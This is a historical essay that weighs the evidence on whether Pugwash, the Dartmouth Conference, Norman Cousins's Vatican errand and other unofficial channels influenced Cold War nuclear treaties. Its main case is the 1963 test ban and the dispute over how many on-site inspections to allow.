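# Did Religious and Unofficial Channels Move Nuclear Arms Control, and Could They Do So for AI?

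## The channels, the treaties and what would count as influence

During the Cold War, governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons through ambassadors and official delegations. People outside government worked on the same problem. Scientists from the American and Soviet blocs met in private, a magazine editor carried messages between heads of government, popes appealed to leaders, and churches published moral judgements on the bomb. Many of these people and organisations later said they had helped bring about the treaties that governments signed in those years. Historians can test some of those claims, and the results are useful now because American and Chinese experts are holding unofficial talks on artificial intelligence and the Vatican has taken up the subject.

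### The channels

The best known of the scientists' channels is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Its origins go back to March 1954, when Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, was far more powerful than its designers expected and scattered radioactive debris over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which warned of the danger and urged scientists to meet to discuss it. Two years later 22 people from ten countries, by the official count, met at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's estate in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists three aims for that first meeting, which were to influence governments, to give scientists a channel to one another and to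 educate the public. Participants came by invitation and as individuals, talked behind closed doors and then published a statement.

Norman Cousins, the editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review* and a campaigner against nuclear weapons, started the Dartmouth Conference in 1960. The Ford Foundation paid for the first meeting, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and the American participants included the diplomat George Kennan and the economist Walt Rostow, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), an essay by a historian of the conference, argues that such talks almost never dissolve a disagreement, but can show each side why the other thinks as it does and where their interests overlap. It adds that people who have met for years, and whom both governments trust, can carry messages when needed.

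A private envoy does only the last of these jobs. Cousins, for example, recalled in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US Soviet Understanding* that an early Dartmouth meeting led him to serve as go-between for the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and President Kennedy. Such a go-between provides a back channel, a private route for messages between leaders that bypasses their diplomats.

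The Holy See, commonly called the Vatican, is the government of the Catholic Church. It exchanges ambassadors with states and signs treaties, so its diplomacy is official, though it has no weapons to bargain with. Its scientific academy, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, admits non-Catholics and can therefore bring together researchers whose governments are at odds. National church bodies, such as conferences of bishops and councils of Protestant churches, mostly address their own countries. They publish judgements on weapons policy, teach them in parishes and lobby legislators, so any influence they have on a treaty comes through domestic opinion.

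Diplomats sort contacts like these by "track". Track 1 is government to government. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, defines Track 1.5 talks as those in which some officials take part in a personal capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 talks include no officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined "Track Two" only in 1981, when such contacts already existed, and these terms fit the older channels badly. Scientists from communist countries often came to Pugwash in official delegations, and Soviet participants at Dartmouth could not stray far from their government's position. For some purposes that was an advantage, because an American who heard a new idea from one of them had reason to think that Moscow knew about it.

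### Deterrence, missile defence, fallout and inspection

Each superpower tried to deter a nuclear attack by making sure it could retaliate. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, gave the standard American account of deterrence while he was secretary of defense. He defined an "assured-destruction capability" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker after absorbing a surprise first strike. Deterrence therefore depends on the weapons that would survive such a strike. The United States kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and McNamara estimated that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A country has a first-strike capability, in the strict sense, when it can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate.

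Missile defence threatens this arrangement. Suppose a country believes that 400 of its warheads must get through to deter its rival, and that 400 would survive a first strike. If the rival builds interceptors that could stop half of them, the country needs 800 to survive. Since military planners assume the worst plausible case, it will probably buy more than that, in case the interceptors work better than they appear to. The rival counts the new missiles and responds in turn. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile, an interceptor.) His own department had already reacted to Soviet defences in this way. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he put recent spending on devices to help American missiles get past those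 defences at about $1.2 billion.

Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, concludes that the two sides could limit offensive weapons by treaty only if they limited defences as well. Supporters of missile defence argued that a defence might save lives if deterrence failed, and that even a limited one might stop an accidental launch or a small attack. McNamara explained the danger of a heavy system but still announced a limited one. President Reagan reopened the argument in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to destroy missiles in flight with satellite-based interceptors and lasers.

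Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later comes down, sometimes very far away. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

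A test ban needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. Experts from both blocs studied the problem at Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted foreign teams to carry out on-site inspections in doubtful cases. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them.

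### The agreements at issue

- 1958: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed that month.
- 1963: The same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It leaves underground tests alone and so avoids the quarrel over inspectors. France and China refused to sign.
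- 1968: In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those with them promised to negotiate towards disarmament.
- 1972: The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002.
- 1987: The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019.
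- 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force without the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and several other states that have not ratified it.
- 2017: The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possession as well as use. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the negotiations.

Several of these agreements gave campaigners less than they had asked for. Burr and Montford count the 1963 treaty as a public health success because it ended most fallout. They also call it a failure because it fell short of the full ban that might have slowed the arms race, and they point out that it made underground testing routine. A channel could therefore have helped produce the treaty without achieving its own goal.

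### Four links

Saying that a channel "influenced" a treaty involves four claims: contact took place, an idea from it reached people with the power to decide, those people changed a belief or a position because of that idea, and the outcome would otherwise have been different.

Researchers on peace talks use the word "transfer" for how ideas from the meeting room reach people outside it. The USIP primer mentions confidential briefings, memos and newspaper articles as ways to do this. How often transfer works is less clear. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of research on dialogue between hostile groups, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) concede that some of the evidence on effectiveness is "dubious" and that there is none on some points.

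The last link is the hardest to establish, as an invented case shows. Two rival states are each about to build an expensive new missile. At a conference, a chemist from one state persuades a chemist from the other that the missile will make both countries less safe. The second chemist writes up the argument for her defence minister. He has supported the missile until now, but her paper changes his mind, and he says so in his diary that night. Six weeks later the two governments agree to cancel. Everyone involved correctly remembers that the conference led to the paper and that the paper changed the minister's mind. Thirty years later the archives open, and the cabinet minutes show that the prime minister had decided to cancel a month before the conference, because the treasury could not pay, and had already told the other government. Had the minister still supported the missile, he would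 have lost the argument. The first three links hold, but the governments would have reached the same agreement without the chemists.

The fourth link can also be stronger or weaker. If the minister had resigned in protest, cancellation might have taken another year, or the legislature might have rejected the deal. A channel can change an agreement's date or terms, or make it easier to ratify, even when it could not have changed whether the agreement happened. Anyone claiming influence therefore has to specify which outcome the channel changed. In an article from American University, the historian Peter Kuznick credits Cousins with making the thaw between Kennedy and Khrushchev possible, which is a claim of the fourth link in its strongest form.

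Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on a government's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which it makes policy. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. Indirect influence has to pass through the same four links, but it involves many more people, which makes it harder to say whose idea reached the government.

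### Process tracing

The usual method for testing stories like these is process tracing, in which the researcher works out what evidence should exist at each step if a causal claim is true, and then looks for it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the tests by how much a result proves. A true claim has to pass a hoop test. If a conference changed a minister's mind, the minister must have met its argument before changing position, so the claim is false if the dates run the other way. Passing proves little, since plenty of false claims would pass too. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim. A memo from the week of the decision, in which the minister names the conference paper as his reason, would come close to settling the third link. Its absence would not refute the claim, because ministers do not always write down their reasons. A straw in the wind is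 weaker evidence that shifts the odds a little either way. Collier calls evidence "doubly decisive" when it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have any.

In an addendum of 2019 Collier points to newer work that replaces these categories with probabilities. The rule underneath is Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

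Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a conference changed a leader's mind, then finds that the leader sent it a warm greeting. Leaders send greetings to conferences for many reasons, so the greeting might be 90 per cent likely if the claim is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false. Finding it would raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. A candid internal memo might be 20 per cent likely to turn up if the claim is true and 1 per cent likely if it is false. Starting again from 50 per cent, finding the memo would raise the estimate to 95 per cent, while searching and finding none would lower it only to 45 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a claim can survive years of fruitless archival research and why even a large collection of tributes adds little support.

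Process tracing also requires taking rival explanations seriously. Gronlund writes that the Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the 1963 treaty. Burr and Montford, working from declassified American documents, find that governments had strong reasons of their own for a treaty: world opinion, pressure from allies, and fear that more countries, above all China, would get the bomb. Both accounts can be right, since the addendum notes that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Scientists had helped to alarm the public about fallout, and the public's reaction worried governments. But crediting the meetings in particular requires showing what they added to pressures that already existed.

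### Why proof is scarce, and what each kind can show

The first link is usually easy to establish because conferences keep lists of who attended. Secrecy makes the later links harder to establish. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant government papers remain classified, and that Pugwash's informality makes its achievements hard to assess. Officials valued these channels partly because they could deny them, and deniable contacts tend to leave few records.

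Hindsight distorts the evidence that does survive. People who know how events turned out overestimate how likely that outcome was, so a conversation held in the spring before a treaty looks like a step towards it. Similar conversations in years without a treaty are left out of the account.

Participants' accounts are also selective, sometimes deliberately. In 1960 the leaders of Pugwash, embarrassed by Eaton's pro-Soviet reputation, resolved to write a "true history" that would correct the impression that he had founded the movement. Twenty-three people attended the first meeting, but the organisers left Eric Burhop, a left-leaning physicist, out of their count so that the gathering would look more centrist. Officials have their own reasons to forget. The 2015 essay on Dartmouth reports that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, used information from the conference in 1984 to improve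 relations with Moscow. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz remembered being "somewhat leery" of such efforts while in office, and more than once having his department tell a foreign government that it had nothing to do with one. Both accounts may be true, since a minister can use information from a channel without wanting its participants to speak for him.

All this suggests a rough order of evidence, strongest first.

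| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal government records from the time, by officials with no stake in the channel | Whether an idea arrived, who took it up and why; sometimes what would have happened otherwise | Many are still closed, and officials may record only respectable reasons |
| Independent reconstruction of a decision from archives and interviews | The order of events, and how well rival explanations fit | Depends on whose archives have opened |
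| Comparison across cases | Whether agreements also come without channels, and channels without agreements | Few cases, and no two alike |
| Later testimony from officials who received the idea | Delivery, and perhaps a change of mind | Courtesy, politics and faded memory |
| Opinion surveys before and after a public statement | A change in what citizens think | The step from citizens to governments is missing |
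| Participants' own accounts | That contact took place, and sometimes that a message went on | Participants seldom saw the decision, and gain from the credit |
| Prizes, greetings and anniversary tributes | Reputation | About as likely without influence as with it |

An effect counts as documented only if records from the time support it, preferably records by people with nothing to gain. A claim that rests on the word of the people said to have had the influence is self-reported, however honest they are. This ranking is not rigid. A participant's diary entry from the night of a meeting may be better evidence than a minister's memoir written thirty years later, and a tribute from a political opponent is better evidence than one from a friend.

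## What participants said they had achieved

Most published claims about Pugwash's influence come from Pugwash itself. In a 2025 booklet, British Pugwash, the movement's UK branch, writes that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons. It usually says how the conferences contributed. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting came up with "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record earth tremors to help detect underground tests from a distance. In 1967, a working group went through the American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suggested ways to make them more acceptable. British Pugwash even credits a study group on conventional forces with setting the stage for the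 INF Treaty.

The phrase "widely credited" does not specify who gives the credit. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, published much the same account on a blog in July 2025, with some identical sentences. Both texts date the signing of the test ban to October 1963, but the three governments signed it on 5 August and it came into force in October. A shared mistake like this is a sign of copying, so the two texts count as one source. Both also present the black-box meeting as an influence on the treaty. The boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty left legal, so any influence must have been indirect.

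The best-known endorsement is the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Pugwash shared with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and served as Pugwash's first secretary-general. The committee gave the prize "for their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms", which does not imply that the efforts worked. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* went a little further and said that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the processes that led to the treaties of 1963 and 1968, the biological weapons convention and SALT I, the US-Soviet arms talks that ended in 1972. This is much more cautious than "laying the foundations". In its *Press release* (1995), the Nobel Committee also said it hoped the award would encourage world leaders to work harder to get rid of nuclear weapons.

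As early as 1965, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told an audience in Paris that he knew "it to be true" that Pugwash had played an essential part in the test ban. He was speaking only two years after the ban, and he was not a leader of Pugwash. But he was giving a tribute to Einstein, and he had lost his security clearance in 1954, so he was badly placed to know why governments had signed.

### An official history

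The leaders of Pugwash began writing their own history early, and their quarrel with Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first meeting, affected what they wrote. Eaton had announced in 1954 that he would turn his house in the village of Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge". In 1955 and 1956 he brought scholars, journalists and diplomats there to talk behind closed doors, speak for themselves and go boating between sessions. The scientists who came in 1957 took over much of this format, and Eaton saw their meeting as one in a series.

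Eaton then became a liability. On American television in 1958 he likened the FBI to the Gestapo, and in 1960 he received the Lenin Peace Prize. The Ford Foundation had just refused to pay for a Pugwash conference, partly because the movement looked too political and partly because Eaton seemed to be funding it already. In May 1960 Edith Russell, Bertrand Russell's wife, complained that a volume of conference proceedings described Eaton as the founder, which led the committee to decide to write a "true history". That September its American members wrote to major newspapers that scientists had planned, organised and directed the conferences, and that Eaton would in future attend only as a guest. Rotblat's official history of 1962 traced a direct line from the atomic scientists of 1945 to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the first conference, and described Eaton as one of several people who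 might have paid.

The Soviet members of the committee thought their colleagues were making too much of the matter. One of them, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, said the leaders distorted the truth too by advertising the meetings as conferences of scientists, which "was not strictly true in all cases". He had a point, because the official list of 22 participants in 1957 included a Harvard law professor.

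None of this bears directly on the treaties, and the manifesto did lead to the 1957 meeting. But Pugwash's leaders wrote their history with American newspapers and foundations in mind, and later writers relied on that history. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of scholarly reviews, point out that Rotblat wrote many of the works on Pugwash, and that Francesco Calogero, one of his successors as secretary-general, wrote most of the Italian ones.

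### A Soviet memo from 1972

Better testimony comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who also held high political office, led the Soviet Pugwash group. On 24 September 1972, four months after the signing of the ABM Treaty, he drafted a memo to the Soviet Academy of Sciences' governing Presidium on what Pugwash had achieved in fifteen years. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista consulted the memo in the Academy's archive. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) translates its main claim, that several Pugwash proposals later came before governments and "were used in working out international agreements and treaties". The agreements Millionshchikov lists include the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty, SALT I, the biological weapons convention and the 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed.

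Evangelista writes that, in Millionshchikov's view, these agreements "resulted from" Pugwash proposals. In the translated sentence, Millionshchikov makes the weaker claim that ideas reached officials and that officials found them useful. This could be true of all six agreements even if every one of them would have come about anyway, because negotiators can use a conference paper to work out the details of an agreement that their government already wants.

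The memo's strengths are that Millionshchikov wrote it within months of the latest events on his list, and that he was writing privately for colleagues in the Academy, some of whom knew enough about Soviet weapons policy to catch him exaggerating. But as Evangelista and colleagues note, he was "seeking to justify continuing support from the government", and programme heads asking for more money nearly always report success. The document is also a draft, so it doesn't show what the Presidium read or whether its members agreed.

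### Rubinson's review and its readers

Decades later, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds work to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, paid for research on what Pugwash had achieved. It gave a grant to the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and the historian Paul Rubinson wrote one of the resulting reports. His *Pugwash literature review* (2019) surveyed the published scholarship. Rubinson found that Pugwash appears mostly in histories of the antinuclear movement and in studies of how national groups worked with or against their governments. He also found its influence hard to assess because its meetings were private, its structure was complicated and it lacks an institutional archive.

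Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarized for the foundation what he took from the report. The historians associated Pugwash mainly with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and Rubinson cited people closely involved in both negotiations who gave the conferences credit. Rubinson also thought that the 1980s "may have been the highpoint" of its influence on Soviet policy. Following Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, Rubinson thought Gorbachev probably would not have become the leader he was without the movement. That judgement is about the movement as a whole, of which Pugwash was a small part.

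The US group operated on very little money. Its leaders estimated in 1963 that they needed $50,000 a year, which Karnofsky put at roughly $500,000 in 2019 money, though the calculator he used gave about $410,000. In most years they got by on half their estimate. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent nearly all of it. In October 1965 it faced a shortfall of about $9,000, and its finances improved only when the Ford Foundation began to help, at one point with about $20,000 a year.

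Karnofsky thought the report made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced politics and had struggled for funds. "[I]f one takes the above points at face value", he thought, this looked like an impressive return on philanthropy, though he had seen only a literature review and no detailed case study. He also doubted that a donor could find such a bargain today, because he could hardly imagine an influential series of conferences between top scientists failing to raise $500,000 a year.

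The return is harder to calculate than the budgets suggest, because they cover only the American group's spending. Each national group paid for its scientists' travel, the central office in London had separate costs, and the Soviet group had state support, as Millionshchikov's memo shows. A literature review also cannot make its sources independent of one another, so if five historians rely on the same participant, their books provide only one witness's account.

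Later readers dropped most of Karnofsky's caution. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a short encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion website, the EA Forum, says the review found "relatively strong evidence" that Pugwash "played a key role in enabling" the treaties of 1963 and 1972. To say that Pugwash enabled a treaty suggests that the treaty might have failed without it. Karnofsky had made the much smaller claim that Pugwash influenced politics "in a direction of" cooperation. Other writers have also claimed less. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on the organisation, contrast its considerable reputation with its "modest impact on world politics".

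### What Gorbachev is supposed to have told Rotblat

The most striking tribute comes from Gorbachev. According to Rubinson's report, he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists "were crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons". Rubinson singles out two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgy Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, who had attended the conferences. The EA Forum entry repeats Gorbachev's remark but qualifies it with "reportedly".

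The earliest traceable version differs in that Gorbachev thanks scientists in general, in a written message to a conference. Metta Spencer, a Canadian sociologist studying the peace movement's effect on Soviet policy, interviewed Rotblat at Eaton's old house in July 1994. *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994) records him as saying that Gorbachev "sent a message to one of our meetings" holding scientists responsible for his new way of thinking. Rotblat added, "There is a record of that."

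Gorbachev did send such a message. In September 1988 Martin Kaplan, then secretary-general of Pugwash, wrote to thank him for one that the Soviet chemist Vitalii Goldanskii had read aloud at the opening of that year's conference in Dagomys, a Soviet resort. But *Letter to Gorbachev* (Kaplan, 1988) does not quote the message, so it cannot confirm Rotblat's memory of it, and Rotblat may have been thinking of another one. Heads of state had sent Pugwash greetings since the 1960s, and reading them out was part of the opening ceremony.

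The wording might have been only a compliment. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had urged people to "learn to think in a new way", and Gorbachev had made "new thinking" the slogan of his foreign policy. In October 1987 the Federation of American Scientists called the similarity "enormously encouraging to Pugwash organizationally". If Gorbachev borrowed the phrase, he or at least his speechwriters knew of the manifesto, but that would not show that Pugwash had changed his mind. Gorbachev and Rotblat launched a public education programme together in 2004, so Gorbachev may have said something stronger to him in person, but the evidence for that would still be Rotblat's word.

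Rotblat was more careful than some of the people who quoted him. In the 1994 transcript he says "I believe — I haven't got definite evidence" that discussions at Pugwash influenced Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader who had been Gorbachev's patron. Peace Magazine printed a shortened version in January 1996, a few weeks after the Nobel ceremony. In that version, *The impact of Pugwash* (Spencer, 1996), the passage begins "We know from subsequent discussions with people" and omits the admission about evidence. The opening words come from an unfinished remark that Rotblat had made about Arbatov a little earlier in the conversation. This was probably ordinary editing for length, but it made something Rotblat only believed read as something he knew.

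### Sorting the testimony

Some participants said things that ran against their own interest, and this testimony deserves extra weight. Rotblat told Spencer that KGB officers came to the meetings, altered papers in translation and in 1973 forced a Soviet scientist to withdraw his name from a statement he had signed. This admission makes his account of the meetings more credible. Ruth Adams, who coordinated the first conference, told Spencer that Pugwash had kept alive "a spirit of international community". When Spencer asked whether it had influenced the Soviet decision that made the INF Treaty possible, she did not claim that it had. In Holdren (1996), *Arms limitation and peace building in the post-cold-war world*, John Holdren, who gave the Nobel lecture on behalf of Pugwash, warned hawks and doves alike against self-congratulation.

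British Pugwash writes that the biological weapons convention "resulted from close cooperation" between Pugwash, the World Health Organization and the chairman of a United Nations committee. But Kaplan, the head of Pugwash, told Gorbachev in his letter that it resulted from President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce such weapons unilaterally. Kaplan had a motive for putting it that way, since he wanted Gorbachev to do the same with chemical weapons, but he still gave the credit to a president rather than to his own organization.

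The same letter shows that participants could argue sincerely and effectively for a false conclusion. Kaplan reported that he and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been working through Pugwash to show that infected meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and that meetings in the United States had done much to dispel American suspicions that a weapons laboratory was responsible. The suspicions were correct. President Yeltsin blamed the military in 1992, and Meselson's later research traced the outbreak to a military site.

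Some of the praise came from officials. British Pugwash quotes the view of McNamara, who later became active in Pugwash, that a secret channel through French Pugwash members in 1967 laid "the foundation" for the Paris talks on Vietnam. Rotblat and Calogero gave Spencer a more modest account, in which the contacts broke down and real negotiations began some time later.

The table ranks the main claims about arms control only by the quality of the testimony, from best to worst. Government records may raise or lower any claim's ranking.

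| Claim | Testimony | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash debates turned Millionshchikov against missile defence | Rotblat in 1994; Millionshchikov's own later note, according to British Pugwash | Names a person, an argument and particular meetings; both sides tell it | Their dates differ; one man's change of mind is not a government's |
| Negotiators used Pugwash proposals in six agreements | Millionshchikov's memo, 1972 | Early, private and Soviet | He needed continued support; it is a draft |
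| Pugwash helped bring about the test ban | Oppenheimer in 1965, the Nobel committee, British Pugwash | Oppenheimer spoke early, and had no post in Pugwash to defend | None of them took part in the decision |
| Pugwash improved the Non-Proliferation Treaty | British Pugwash | The 1967 working group is easy to check | No sign of which suggestions governments adopted |
| The biological weapons convention came from Pugwash's cooperation with others | British Pugwash; Millionshchikov's list | Two sources, one of them early | Kaplan credited Nixon |
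| Pugwash shaped Gorbachev's views | Rotblat, and later writers | Gorbachev did send a message | Its words are missing, and the claim grew in retelling |

Rotblat could see when a Soviet colleague began to argue differently, but he had to infer what that colleague then did in Moscow. When Millionshchikov came back asking for more detailed arguments, Rotblat concluded that he had taken the American case to the generals. The inference is reasonable, but only someone in Moscow could confirm it. Spencer had been looking for such people to find out whether Western ideas lay behind "reasonable sufficiency", the Gorbachev-era doctrine that the Soviet Union needed only enough forces to defend itself. She expected the answer to be yes, but she told Rotblat in 1994 that she "never got proof from the Russians". He suggested that she ask Arbatov.

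## The 1963 test ban: Norman Cousins, a Vatican errand and the scientists

The 1963 test ban is a good case to search for proof because the US government has released much of its file on the treaty. The file includes letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, cables from the negotiators and a note by the secretary of state about Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who went to Moscow as a private envoy. Nearly all of these papers are American, so they give much better evidence of what Washington did than of why Moscow changed its mind.

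On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. The first would have banned all nuclear tests and let foreign inspectors investigate suspicious tremors. The second would have allowed underground tests and required no inspectors. The Soviet government quickly rejected both, as Burr and Montford recount. Eleven months later it accepted a treaty much like the second.

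### An errand for the Vatican

In *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, Cousins (1971) traced his mission to a Dartmouth Conference meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, which coincided with the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Felix Morlion, a priest who ran a university in Rome, came hoping that the pope could help. Pope John appealed publicly for peace that week, and Morlion then asked the Soviet delegates whether Moscow would receive Cousins for private talks on the Vatican's behalf. Soon afterwards Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, telephoned Cousins to suggest that he see Khrushchev on 14 December.

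Cousins told the White House about his trip, since American law restricts what private citizens may discuss with foreign leaders, and Kennedy called him in before he left. By Cousins's account, the president expected Khrushchev to complain that Washington had no interest in better relations. Kennedy wanted Cousins to correct that impression, and said that no one in American politics was "more eager than I am" to get past Cold War hostility. He also mentioned a test ban as a step the two countries could take at once.

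Vatican officials wanted Cousins to seek better treatment for believers of every faith in the Soviet Union, and Cardinal Augustin Bea asked for the release of Josyf Slipyi, a Ukrainian archbishop who had spent eighteen years in captivity. They also wanted Khrushchev to know how much the pope valued peace, but by Cousins's account none of them raised nuclear testing. The Vatican's chief of protocol warned him that all sides would probably have to disown the mission if it became public.

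The case for Cousins's importance comes mainly from Lawrence Wittner, the historian of the antinuclear movement. In *Looking Back*, Wittner argues that Cousins "played a critical role" in the treaty. He describes a meeting of more than three hours at which Khrushchev offered to meet Kennedy "more than halfway" and said he wanted to conclude a test ban "right away". Wittner's source for both remarks is Cousins's 1972 book. Five days after the meeting, on 19 December, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about testing.

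Some time before his next trip to Moscow, Cousins described the visit to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, whose own write-up is now the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. This earlier account matches the 1971 article on several small points, including Khrushchev's remark that Lenin forgave his enemies while Stalin killed his friends. In Rusk's version, Khrushchev says that Soviet journalists "don't know how to handle good news" when Cousins passes on a Vatican complaint about Soviet propaganda, but in the article he says much the same thing in an anecdote about Marshal Tito of Yugoslavia. The article also puts Kennedy's announcement of the missiles in Cuba a day too early, but these are ordinary slips for someone writing nine years later.

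More importantly, Rusk recorded no message from Kennedy and no remark by Khrushchev about a test ban. In his memorandum, the talk about testing comes from Zhukov, a well-connected Russian whom Khrushchev told Cousins to see. Zhukov said that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy towards the West, and suggested seeking them on nuclear testing, Berlin and outer space. Rusk may have left things out, and the published text omits several paragraphs that its editors describe as concerning the Vatican mission. But we have only Cousins's word that Khrushchev was eager for a test ban in that conversation. Because Rusk was writing down what Cousins told him, the memorandum shows that Cousins's story stayed fairly stable for eight years, but it can't confirm what Khrushchev said.

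The timing suggests that the visit may have prompted Khrushchev's letter of 19 December, but he had much of the content ready before Cousins landed. Kuznick's *Norman Cousins* credits the visit with breaking an impasse, but also describes an earlier letter, written after the Cuban crisis, in which Khrushchev had already called for an end to all nuclear tests. (Wittner must therefore be wrong to call the December letter the first direct communication between Khrushchev and Kennedy since the crisis.) On 30 November Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, had also talked to Rusk about how to monitor a ban. Cousins may have convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy would welcome an offer, or affected which week he made it, but there is little sign that he affected its content.

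### Three inspections or ten

In the letter Khrushchev accepted the principle of on-site inspection, which his government had rejected a year earlier, and offered two or three visits a year. He thought this would satisfy the United States because, as he understood it, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied on 28 December, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Even that was a concession from the twelve to twenty the United States had previously requested.

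The United States based its figures on inspecting about one in five of the tremors that distant instruments could not identify. Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the figure of twelve inspections came from Soviet scientists' claim that their country had no more than 60 such tremors a year. American scientists had put the number higher, so their government had asked for up to twenty inspections. Then a US research programme called Vela showed that Soviet territory had fewer of these tremors than the Americans had thought, and the United States lowered its demand.

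A simple calculation shows why the Americans resisted three. Suppose a government hides three tests among 60 unexplained tremors in a year, and inspectors choose *k* of the tremors at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the tests is

1 − (60 − *k*)/60 × (59 − *k*)/59 × (58 − *k*)/58

With three inspections this comes to about 15 per cent, and with ten to about 43 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors, but the gap between three and ten would remain. Dean also objected that a government with only three visits a year would never dare use them all, so three would in practice mean one.

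Khrushchev still feared spies, and in March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to the inspections he had offered. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets about Soviet forces to the Americans and the British. Burr and Montford add that Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, since senior Americans had talked about the intelligence that inspections would bring.

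### How Moscow got the wrong number

Dean met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York at the end of October 1962 and again on 7 November. The Soviet side thought it had heard the offer in the October conversation, but no American record of it from the time survives. In Dean's account, written in February 1963, Kuznetsov asks in October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and Dean answers "emphatically no". At the second meeting Kuznetsov reads aloud a memorandum from Khrushchev containing the same figures and reminds Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean explains that by small he means nearer eight to ten.

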